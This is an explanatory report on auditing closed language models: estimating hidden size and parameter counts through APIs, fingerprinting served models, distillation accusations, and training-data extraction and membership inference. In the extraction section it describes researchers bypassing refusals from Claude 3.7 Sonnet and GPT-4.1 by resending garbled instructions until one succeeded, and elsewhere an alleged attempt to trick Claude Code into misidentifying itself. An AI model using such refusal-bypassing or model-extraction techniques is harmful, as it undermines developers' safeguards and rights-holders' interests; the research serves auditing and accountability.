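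Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published an estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden size in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs in February 2024 and found that the singular values dropped steeply somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, which suggested a hidden size of about 4,600. They nevertheless guessed that it was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and errors can only push the measurement up. Each corrupted output may add a dimension to the measurement, so 504 of them could make a hidden size of 4,096 look like 4,600.

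The blog post *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs* proposed 4,608 instead and gave it about even odds. That number is 9 × 512, and Nvidia's A100 chip has 108 processing units, also a multiple of 9, so the chip can divide the work evenly among them. I find this more convincing.

The number lies inside the measured range, so it can be explained without assuming corrupted outputs. OpenAI has also used hidden sizes that are not powers of two. The hidden size of babbage-002 is 1,536, or 3 × 512, and that of GPT-3 was 12,288, or 3 × 4,096, according to a post in the OpenAI forum thread *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*.

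### How large was GPT-3.5 Turbo?

OpenAI began running ChatGPT on GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1 March 2023 and never disclosed the model's parameter count. Many people assumed it was 175 billion, the size of GPT-3. The price was an early reason to doubt this, since it was a tenth of the price of davinci, the largest GPT-3 model. In April, xcorr guessed in *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2023) that the new model was a further-trained version of Curie, a much smaller GPT-3 model.

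That October, *CodeFusion* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023) gave a different number, listing GPT-3.5 Turbo at 20 billion parameters in a comparison of the researchers' own small code-writing model with several larger ones. The researchers worked at Microsoft, OpenAI's closest partner, so the figure looked like inside knowledge. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5 might be a strong example of the efficiency potential* called it a "leak", in quotation marks, and suggested that OpenAI had compressed GPT-3.

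Singh and colleagues withdrew the paper four days after posting it because the figure, which they called "inappropriately sourced conjecture" in their notice, came from a press article. *Clearing up confusion*, a post on the programmers' site DEV Community, traces the notice's link to a *Forbes* article from February 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo had not come out yet, so *Forbes* was not reporting the size of a released version.

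The hidden size is better evidence, but it gives a parameter count only with further assumptions. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, use a formula for dense models built like Meta's Llama. With the proportions of Llama 3 8B, it comes to:

**parameters ≈ 13 × layers × h² + 2 × vocabulary × h**

The first term covers the parameters in the layers, and the second covers those in the table that turns tokens into vectors and the matrix that turns the last vector into scores. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which gives 7.0 billion parameters for the first term and 1.1 billion for the second. The true total is 8.03 billion.

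The rank gives the hidden size, h, but not the number of layers. Finlayson and colleagues therefore estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's size by comparing it with known models. Most models with a hidden size of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, so they inferred that GPT-3.5 Turbo probably had about 7 billion active parameters. With a hidden size of 4,608, 32 layers and a vocabulary of 100,000, the formula gives nearly 10 billion.

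A dense model with 175 billion parameters and a hidden size of 4,608 would need about 630 layers, which nobody would build. GPT-3.5 Turbo also cannot have been GPT-3 with further training, because ordinary further training doesn't change the hidden size.

The 20 billion figure is harder to dismiss, because GPT-3.5 Turbo may have been a mixture of experts. A dense model of that size would need about 70 layers, which is oddly deep for its width, but extra experts add parameters without changing the hidden size. *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs* put the likely total at three or four times 7 billion, or 21 to 28 billion, so *Forbes* could have been about right by luck.

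Open models show how little the hidden size says about the total. These four, from the list that Ellis and colleagues used, all have a hidden size of 2,048:

| Model | Layers | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 16 | 1.48 billion | 1.48 billion |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36 | 3.09 billion | 3.09 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 16 | 1.28 billion | 6.92 billion |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | 48 | 3.4 billion | 30.5 billion |

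The total parameter counts differ by a factor of about 20, but the active counts differ by a factor of less than 3. Roughly 7 to 10 billion active parameters is therefore a reasonable estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the total remains unknown. xcorr's hunch that the model was much smaller has held up better than the assumption that it had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI could settle the hidden size by letting Carlini and colleagues publish their figure, although they tested different versions of the model than Finlayson and colleagues did.

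### How developers restricted their APIs

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. Both research teams had relied on logit bias to change the log probabilities the API returned. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a customer wrote that since 3 March logit bias no longer did this, though it still influenced which tokens the model produced.

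Log probabilities have since become scarcer. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, checked which closed models still return them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned up to 20 per token. GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return up to five, but only in some configurations. Anthropic has never offered them for any Claude model. Google offered 20 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and none with Gemini 3.0 Pro or 3.1 Pro. It may have removed the feature after launch. A developer reported in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that it had worked on previews of both Gemini 3 models until the day of the post.

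Finlayson and colleagues point out that full outputs also help anyone who wants to distil a model. Distillation probably worries developers more than disclosure of the hidden size, so preventing it may have been their main reason for restricting outputs.

Some other services do return log probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned them. These included the endpoints for every available xAI model, but many of the others served open-weight models, whose dimensions are already public.

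OpenAI has not closed this route completely, because it still offers logit bias on some models. Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders can use this setting to recover the scores even when the API returns no log probabilities. They estimated that the measurement was about ten times cheaper when the API offered both features. Removing logit bias would stop the method, but customers use the setting for legitimate purposes such as blocking unwanted words.

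A developer could also make the measurement give a false result. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small's hidden size of 768 look like 1,024 by padding its final matrix with extra directions too weak to noticeably affect its predictions. Developers now know about the method, so anyone who measures a closed model has to allow for this kind of tampering.

### NightVision

In July 2026 Ellis and colleagues published NightVision, a method designed for the restricted APIs. It needs no logit bias and only one log probability at a time, that of the token the model produced, so each request fills in one cell of the table of scores. NightVision uses strange prompts that almost any token might follow, and repeats them until the same tokens have turned up under many prompts. Those cells form a block with no gaps, and the rank argument applies to this block as before.

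It then estimates the number of layers from response times. A model has to process the whole prompt before it can write anything, and attention relates each token to the others. For long prompts, the delay before the first token therefore grows roughly in proportion to:

**layers × hidden size × (prompt length)²**

Ellis and colleagues timed models of known dimensions to find the constant of proportionality. They could then use the constant and an unknown model's hidden size to solve for its number of layers, and put the layer count and hidden size into the parameter formula.

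Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. The estimated hidden size was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. For models above 3 billion parameters, the estimated number of layers and parameter count were off by up to about 53% on average when the researchers supplied the correct hidden size, which an outsider would have to estimate. A test of larger models used the estimated hidden size instead, and the average errors were about 40% for hidden size, 25% for layers and 65% for parameters.

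For parameter counts, that is an error of a factor of 1.65 if the estimate is too high and almost 3 if it is too low. Li's much cheaper test, which measures knowledge of obscure facts, had a median error of a factor of 1.59 on open models.

When NightVision fails, it tends to underestimate the hidden size. If too few tokens appear under enough prompts, the block is too small to show all the directions. For Llama 3.1 8B, even with the largest budget, the drop appeared between 1,655 and 3,077, well short of the true 4,096. None of the test models had a hidden size above 4,096, which is a third of GPT-3's in 2020.

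The amount of data needed is also a practical obstacle. NightVision typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $1 million at GPT-5.4's input price of $2.50 per million tokens. The largest budget amounts to 20 billion requests, which would take about 230 days at a thousand per second. By then, the developer might have replaced the model.

Ellis and colleagues did not try NightVision on a closed service, where conditions are worse. Claude and the Gemini 3 models return no log probabilities, so the first stage cannot run, and timing alone gives only the product of the number of layers and the hidden size. Even when a service returns log probabilities, they can differ between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the same one-letter prompt for two weeks and got slightly different values each time. These differences come partly from batching, because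 the other requests a chip is handling affect the rounding, and partly from routing, because successive requests may go to different machines. Both make the drop in variation harder to see.

The timing stage is probably even more fragile. In the tests, each model ran on one chip and answered one request at a time. On a busy service, a request may wait for a place in a batch, and the wait varies with traffic. Irregular delays such as this add noise to the estimate, though averaging many requests would reduce it. A constant network delay does not affect the estimate, which depends on how fast response time grows with prompt length.

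Averaging would not help if the developer split each request across several chips. If eight chips shared the work perfectly, the model would appear to have an eighth of its actual layers. Ellis and colleagues can correct for different hardware, and their errors stayed at around 50% when they moved between two types of Nvidia chip. But the correction requires timing other models on the same system as the target, and OpenAI or Anthropic may not offer a suitable model of known size.

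Newer designs can also cause errors. The Qwen 3.5 models replace attention in some layers with a mechanism whose computation does not grow with the square of the prompt length. Their response times followed a different line from those of the other models, so an investigator who did not know about the design would count too few layers.

The parameter formula also assumes a dense model. In their tests, Ellis and colleagues took some of each model's proportions from a registry when available, but no registry covers closed models. For Qwen 3 30B-A3B, even with the correct hidden size and number of layers, the default proportions give 3.2 billion parameters, which is close to its 3.4 billion active parameters but only about a tenth of its total.

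## Identifying which model is being served and what it was built from

Measuring a model through an API only makes sense if the API is serving the advertised model. A reseller may have substituted a cheaper model, and a developer may be selling, under its own name, a model it built on someone else's. These cases raise four questions, and people often answer one while believing they have answered another.

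| Question | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Is this the same model as that one? | Matching answers to chosen prompts |
| Is it a modified version? | Small but steady differences from the original's answers |
| Do the two share a base model? | The same tokeniser or hidden size, the same wrong answers about obscure facts, names left behind in the software |
| Did one train on the other's outputs? | The provider's records of who sent which requests, and the accused developer's training data |

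If a company downloads the weights of Meta's Llama and trains them further, its model and Llama share a base. If it instead starts from random weights and trains on text generated by Llama, the two models share no parameters, even if their outputs are similar. A difference in hidden size can rule out a shared base, as it did for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3, but a match doesn't prove one, because many unrelated models have the same hidden size.

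### Fingerprinting

In a fingerprinting test, the investigator sends a model a fixed set of prompts, and a classifier trained on known models' answers picks the closest match. The best-known test, *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), uses eight prompts chosen from about 50 candidates. Some candidates ask the model who made it. Others make a harmful request, since each model tends to refuse in its own words, or mix several languages to see which one the model answers in.

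One model can sound quite different in two products because operators give it different hidden instructions and different amounts of randomness, which makes it harder to identify. Pasquini and colleagues therefore collected answers from 42 model versions, each under 75 setups, and tested the classifier on setups with instructions not used in its training. It identified the right version 95% of the time, and 90% of the time with only the first three prompts.

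The classifier's accuracy fell to 81% when it had not been trained on a model and had only a stored sample of its answers. Investigators will usually be in that position, because new models appear constantly. Llama 3 70B was the hardest of the 42 models to identify, at about 85%, mostly because the classifier confused it with models that other companies had fine-tuned from it.

*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested LLMmap on 22 modified models and found that it usually failed to identify the parent, though that confusion might suggest it would do well. Its first choice was the true parent in only 5 cases, and the true parent was among its top three in 11.

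Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used LLMmap to check "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to closed models, often in countries where the developers don't sell it. They traced 17 such services through 187 research papers, then tested 24 endpoints from three of them, counting each model offered by a service as one endpoint. Eleven endpoints did not match the advertised model.

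In a controlled test where Zhang and colleagues knew which model each endpoint served, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints serving the standard model and missed 5% of substitutions. At that rate, 24 endpoints serving the standard model would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so most of the eleven flagged endpoints were probably serving something else.

It is much less clear what they were serving instead. In two of the eleven cases, the closest match was a larger and more expensive OpenAI model than the one advertised, which a cheating reseller would have no reason to supply. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition, which is implausible for such a small model. LLMmap picks the nearest model in its database even when none fits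 well, and both GLM matches were poor. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as supporting evidence of a model's identity rather than proof.

### Model equality testing

With a single suspect and a trusted reference, an investigator can ask the narrower question of whether two sets of answers come from the same source. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a statistical two-sample test. Models choose words partly at random, so even identical models give varying answers, and the tester needs many answers from each source.

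The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same character. The test statistic is then:

**average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the API's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets**

Suppose answers from the reference agree with one another at 120 positions on average, answers from the API at 130, and pairs with one answer from each at 110. The statistic is 120 + 130 − 2 × 110 = 30. If one model had written everything, the three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to zero. To check whether 30 could be due to chance, the tester pools the answers, splits them randomly into two new sets and recalculates the statistic, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits reach 30, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

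In simulations with ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected about 77% of modifications such as quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits) and watermarking (biasing the model's word choice so that the operator can recognise its text later). It detected fine-tuning on a thousand examples more than half the time. When Gao and colleagues swapped in a different model, the test always detected the change except within the Llama family, where it missed, for example, about a quarter of swaps between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B.

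They then audited 31 endpoints at which nine companies were serving Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes those weights, so there was a true reference to compare against. Eleven of the 31 differed from it. The false-alarm rate was 1%, so chance would explain less than one. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test and Together AI's passed every test. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, which the paper discloses.)

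An honest company can fail this test if it runs the right weights at lower precision or with slightly different settings. Some of the gaps were large, though. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

The test is weakest at detecting mild reductions in precision. It had trouble telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, and Gao and colleagues accepted either as genuine in the audit. Li cites a later study in which tests on output text missed quantisation about half the time. This hardly matters for questions about training, since an operator can lower the precision once the model is trained. It matters more for estimates of size, because working out the number of parameters from speed requires knowing how many bytes each one takes up, which this test can't reliably show.

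Closed models pose a further problem because outsiders have no reference weights. Comparing a reseller with the official API, as Zhang and colleagues did, can expose substitutions, though it missed 19% of them in the controlled test. Comparing the official API with itself a month earlier can show that the developer changed something, but not what changed.

### Token counts and shared mistakes

Each model family tends to have its own tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Many APIs report how many tokens a prompt contained because they charge by the token. If two models share a tokeniser, their counts for the same texts should match, apart from a constant difference when one service adds hidden instructions to every prompt.

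*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, August 2026) tested whether token counts reveal if two models belong to the same family. Chen sent 30 texts to pairs of models and calculated the difference between the two token counts for each text. A pair's score was the share of texts with the most common difference. If three texts come to 10, 25 and 40 tokens on one model and 14, 29 and 45 on the other, the differences are 4, 4 and 5, so the score is two-thirds.

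In the first 12 pairs, every pair from the same family scored at least 0.79, and no unrelated pair scored above 0.53. Chen set the cut-off at 0.725 and kept it there for a test on 12 new pairs. Six of these were unusable because the services limited requests, refused them or left out the counts. Among the other six, the method correctly identified both unrelated pairs but only two of the four related ones.

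Six pairs are too few to give an accurate error rate. The 95% interval for the share of related pairs the method would catch runs from 15% to 85%. One pair it missed was DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro, in versions labelled with release dates, which scored 0.43. The same two models without dates in their names had scored 0.79 in the first round. Something about the tokeniser, the hidden instructions or the way the service counts tokens must have changed, but we can't tell which from the counts.

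Matching token counts indicate that two models use the same tokeniser, but they don't show whether the models' weights have a common origin, because a company can train a model from scratch with a tokeniser that somebody else published.

Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of a common origin than shared correct answers. Two models can both know when an obscure college opened because both developers' data included the same web page. If they repeatedly give the same wrong answers to such questions, a common origin becomes more likely. Li uses the rate of matching wrong answers on rare facts to distinguish models that share weights from independent retrains. The test can also point to shared base models within one company, and it needs no access to the weights. A popular misconception could still produce the same error in unrelated models, which is one reason to use facts that hardly anyone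 writes about.

### When a model says it is ChatGPT

Sometimes a new model, asked who made it, answers that it is ChatGPT or Claude, and people share the screenshot as proof of copying. Pasquini and colleagues collected 14 models that gave the wrong name:

| Model | Developer | What it claimed to be |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Microsoft | GPT-4 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | Upstage | GPT-3 |
| Qwen2 7B | Alibaba | A DeepMind model |
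| Gemma 1.1 7B | Google | Jasper or GPT-3 |

Nobody seriously thinks that Google built Gemma from Jasper, a commercial writing assistant.

A language model has no memory of its own training. Asked for its name, it produces one that tends to follow such questions in the text it learned from, and since late 2022 many pasted conversations have appeared on the web in which the assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT. Pasquini and colleagues think the usual cause is training on other models' outputs, mostly OpenAI's. Even if they are right, those outputs could have come from deliberate distillation, a public dataset or stray web pages, and the name alone isn't enough to determine which. The operator can also write a name into the model's hidden instructions.

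Wrong names are still useful for fingerprinting, because each version tends to give the same wrong name every time. Phi-3-mini identifies itself as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly identifies itself as Phi, so asking a model its name helps distinguish the two. Of the naming questions, "Who created you?" produced the most consistent answers.

### Why an accurate test can still accuse the wrong models

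Suppose a developer believes that other companies have built on its model, and it tests 1,000 models from a public website. Only ten are derivatives of its model. The test correctly flags 95% of derivatives and correctly clears 95% of the other models.

1. Of the 10 derivatives, it flags 9.5 on average.
2. Of the 990 unrelated models, it flags 5%, or 49.5.
3. That makes 59 flags, of which 9.5, or 16%, are correct.

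Five out of six accusations would be false. Cutting the false-alarm rate to the 3% that LLMmap achieved in the controlled test would raise the share of correct accusations to only 24%.

A second test of the same accuracy would raise the share of correct flags from 16% to 78% if its errors were independent of the first test's. They probably wouldn't be, since both tests are likely to flag a model that isn't a derivative but happens to sound like the target. Having good reason to suspect a particular model before testing it helps more. If half of the models tested were derivatives, 95% of the flags would be correct, so a flag on a model already under suspicion is much more credible than one from a sweep of a thousand.

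### A confirmed derivation

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, released a model called Composer 2. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users spotted references to Kimi, the model family of the Chinese developer Moonshot, and pressed Cursor for an explanation. Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public.

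Moonshot also confirmed the derivation, saying in a post reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor used K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Because both companies have confirmed it, the derivation is as well established as anything in this field. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* adds that a later version, Composer 2.5, has the same base.

How much of Composer 2 came from Kimi is less certain. eWeek reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute behind the final model, which would mean Cursor used about three times as much compute as had gone into the base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that he described a quarter of the pretraining, which would mean Cursor used that much on pretraining alone and did its reinforcement learning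 on top. Anyone who estimated Composer's training compute from Cursor's own chips would have missed Moonshot's share.

As with miqu, the leaked Mistral model, people noticed something odd and the developer chose to respond. No statistical test was involved, and fingerprinting might well have missed the connection, given how much training Cursor had added.

### The distillation accusations

Distillation leaves no shared weights to find, so detecting it requires other evidence. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models. Lawfare reports Anthropic's figures of 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and mentions a case of 100,000 queries to Google's Gemini.

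Only the provider can see such a campaign, because outsiders can't link the accounts to one another. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, which any busy customer might reach, so the pattern doesn't show in any single account.

The American government also made this accusation in April, in a memo from Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) gave a much more detailed version, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

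Much of the advisory concerns accounts and traffic. It describes resellers known as "transfer stations" that hide where a request comes from, premium subscriptions that whole teams share, and software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one. It tells American companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

Records like these can show who sent requests and how many, but not what the sender did with the answers. According to the same advisory, MiniMax also used Anthropic's Claude Code for its own software development, which would generate a lot of traffic without any of it becoming training data. Proving distillation requires the accused company's training data, or an account from someone who has seen it. The agencies may have such evidence from intelligence work.

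A model's outputs can't fill this gap on their own. A model may resemble Claude or use Claude's name because its developer trained it on Claude's outputs, but stray web text can have the same effect. The absence of these traces also doesn't prove that a company didn't train on Claude's outputs. The agencies say that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into identifying itself as a MiniMax product, and answers collected that way might not mention Claude.

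The agencies advise providers to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, with the stated purpose of making the answers less valuable. If a provider made the alterations distinctive, it could later check whether a suspect's new model had picked them up, which could connect the two kinds of evidence.

Some details in the advisory don't hold up. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but August is still outside their own dates. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. These mistakes don't refute the main charge, though they are a reason to grade each item separately.

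The advisory also calls distillation the core of these companies' AI development, a claim that is hard to judge from the volume of data. If the 16 million exchanges with Claude averaged a thousand tokens each, they totaled 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. But developers use far less data for post-training, where a few billion tokens of a stronger model's reasoning could make a large difference.

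### The replies

The sharpest dispute is over Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that in July Kratsios accused the company of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5. Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, which would have left Moonshot 15 days to research, distil, train and release a frontier model (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

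The timeline is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's outputs. It is a weaker argument against the September advisory's claim that Moonshot used "significant" Fable data in training K3, because a company could add such data to a nearly finished model within two weeks. In July, researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said there was no evidence for the distillation claims, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

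Chinese officials rejected the September advisory within a day. The Foreign Ministry urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to self-reliance but said she had not read the specific reports (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026).

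The Commerce Ministry went further, calling the accusations groundless and threatening countermeasures if the United States acted on them, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also defended distillation as a neutral and common technique that American companies use too, but this defense did not settle how much the six companies had used it. The ministry said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, but it did not name any. Composer 2 would not be an example, since Cursor started from Kimi's weights.

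## Finding out what a model was trained on

Authors and publishers often suspect that a company has trained on their text, as Anthropic suspected of its Chinese rivals. They usually have less evidence than Anthropic had, because they have no traffic records. They can try to get the model to recite the text, test whether it predicts the text suspiciously well, or look for records of what the company collected. Recitation is the best evidence they can get from the model itself.

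### Extraction

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce a passage from its training data. It can prove that the passage was in the data, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long passage word for word by luck. Suppose a model has never seen a book but can guess each next token half the time, since ordinary prose is fairly predictable. It will complete a given run of seven tokens, or about five words, once in 128 attempts on average. For 50 tokens, or about 37 words, the odds are about one in a thousand trillion. Researchers usually require at least 50 tokens.

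A model can reproduce a long passage it was never trained on if the prompt gives the passage away. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, asked an open model to repeat passages, and it did so equally well whether or not they came from its training data. A similar problem affects a published method that searches for a prompt to draw out a given passage and counts it as a success if the prompt is shorter than the passage. The method got Llama 2 13B to produce a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also worked on something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, years after Meta trained the model.

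Cooper and colleagues want every extraction test to include similar text that the model can't have seen. They tried this on Wikipedia with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. Given the start of a passage, the model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.5% of passages from its training data and about 1.8% of comparable passages outside it. About a quarter of the apparent successes were therefore predictable text.

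The most thorough test on closed models is by Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*. In August and September 2025, they gave four models the opening words of a book with an instruction to continue it verbatim, then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent garbled versions of the instruction until one got through. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

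| Model | Garbled attempts needed | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other attempts, across thirteen books, recovered 10% or less. Even a small share can be conclusive evidence that a model was trained on the text. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that was about 3,700 words.

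Extracting a passage from a model shows that the passage was in the training data, but not that the rest of the book was, or where the developer got it. Anthropic has bought and scanned millions of printed books, so a passage from a novel that Claude reproduces could have come from a purchased copy, a pirate site or fans quoting it online.

### Why a failed extraction proves nothing

Ahmed and colleagues got no result on any of the four models for two of the books they tried. One was *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended, which they included as a control and expected to fail. The other was *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel taken from Books3, a collection of more than 190,000 books that circulated online and that developers have used for training. If any of the four developers trained on Books3, the test gave the same result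 for a novel in its model's training data as for one that was not.

Refusals can also hide text a model has memorized. GPT-4.1 stopped reproducing *Harry Potter* at the end of the first chapter. When the researchers restarted from the opening of each chapter and retried after refusals, they got more of the text.

Even a model that never refuses may have memorised far more text than it will reproduce when prompted. Cooper and colleagues had access to the weights of Llama 3.1 70B, so they could calculate the exact probability that it would produce a given 50-token passage. By comparing books in the training data with similar books outside it, they found that even a probability of 1e-21, or 1e-27 for some books, was too high to explain without memorisation. Someone who could only prompt the model would need around 1e21 attempts to see a passage with a probability of 1e-21 once.

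### How much of a book counts as memorised

Short matches have caused the biggest recent dispute in this field. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books held out of the fine-tuning. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single verbatim passages of more than 460 words. Even models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text from other authors' books.

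Cooper, one of the researchers behind the *Harry Potter* experiment, accepts the long passages but rejects the 85–90% figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). That figure is the share of the book's words that fall inside a matching run of five or more words, pooled over 100 outputs for each excerpt. At the guessing rate assumed above, a model that had never seen the book but was given the right lead-in would have a better than even chance of producing a given five-word run at least once in 100 attempts. The summaries also supply names, events and some of the original wording. Liu and colleagues removed five-word runs that already appeared in the prompt, but a model could still rebuild a sentence from scattered words in the summary. Cooper found 24 results that claimed to cover 20% to 51% of a book but had no matching run longer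 than 20 words.

A revised version of the paper breaks the matches down by length, and the results largely support the objection. Models fine-tuned on a different author covered 48.5% of a book on average, but only 5.6% of the covered words, or roughly 3% of a typical book, were in runs of 50 or more. Some books were far above that average. GPT-4o produced 69% of *Coraline* and 44% of *Twilight* in runs of at least 50 words. The revision also compares the test books with outputs written for unrelated books. This measures how often common phrases match by chance, but not leakage, since a summary of one book doesn't reveal the wording of another.

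Liu and colleagues then argue that the developers trained on complete pirated copies. They searched two large collections of web text and found no exact match for about 90% of the extracted passages longer than 150 words. But when they ignored punctuation and capitalisation, only about 13% had no match, so most of the long passages are on the open web in some form. They also point out that 80 of the 81 books are in Books3 or Library Genesis (LibGen), a huge pirate library. But they did not compare this with the share for similar books that the models did not memorise, and LibGen holds so many well-known books that nearly all of those might be there too.

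### Membership inference

Membership inference doesn't require the model to recite anything. The usual test measures loss, which is how badly the model predicts a text:

**loss = −(sum of the log probabilities of the tokens) ÷ (number of tokens)**

Training on a text lowers the model's loss on it, so a low loss is a reason to suspect that the developer trained on that text. But a text can also have a low loss because it is easy to predict. A nursery rhyme might have a loss of 1.5 and a chemistry paper 2.9, even if the developer trained on the paper and not the rhyme.

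Investigators therefore calibrate the test with a reference model, which is similar to the target but trained without the text. If the reference model's loss is 1.5 on the rhyme and 3.1 on the paper, the paper is more suspicious, because the target predicts it better than expected. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes a stronger version, in which investigators train many reference models, some with the text and some without, and check which group's losses the target's loss resembles more.

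One measure of a test's accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a text from the training data (a member) gets a more suspicious score than a text from outside it (a non-member), so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Another is the share of members the test catches when it wrongly flags only 1% of non-members. The second matters more for making an accusation, because a test can have a respectable AUC and still be unable to identify any particular text with confidence.

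### Why the early successes were misleading

Early papers on membership inference reported AUCs of up to 0.8 on large language models, according to *SoK* (2024), a review of the field. The researchers mostly didn't know what was in the training data, so they treated texts from before the model's cutoff as members and later texts as non-members. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan and colleagues (2024) tested five attacks on the Pythia models, whose training data, the Pile, is public and has a proper held-out portion. Most of the attacks did little better than guessing.

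Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, then showed how far dates alone could explain the earlier results. They built simple classifiers that looked only at the words in each text and never queried a model. On all eight published test sets they tried, these did better than the best attack that had access to the model. Four of them are below:

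| Test set | Measure | Best attack using the model | Classifier that never saw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.88 | 0.914 |
| Gutenberg | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv, adjacent months | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |

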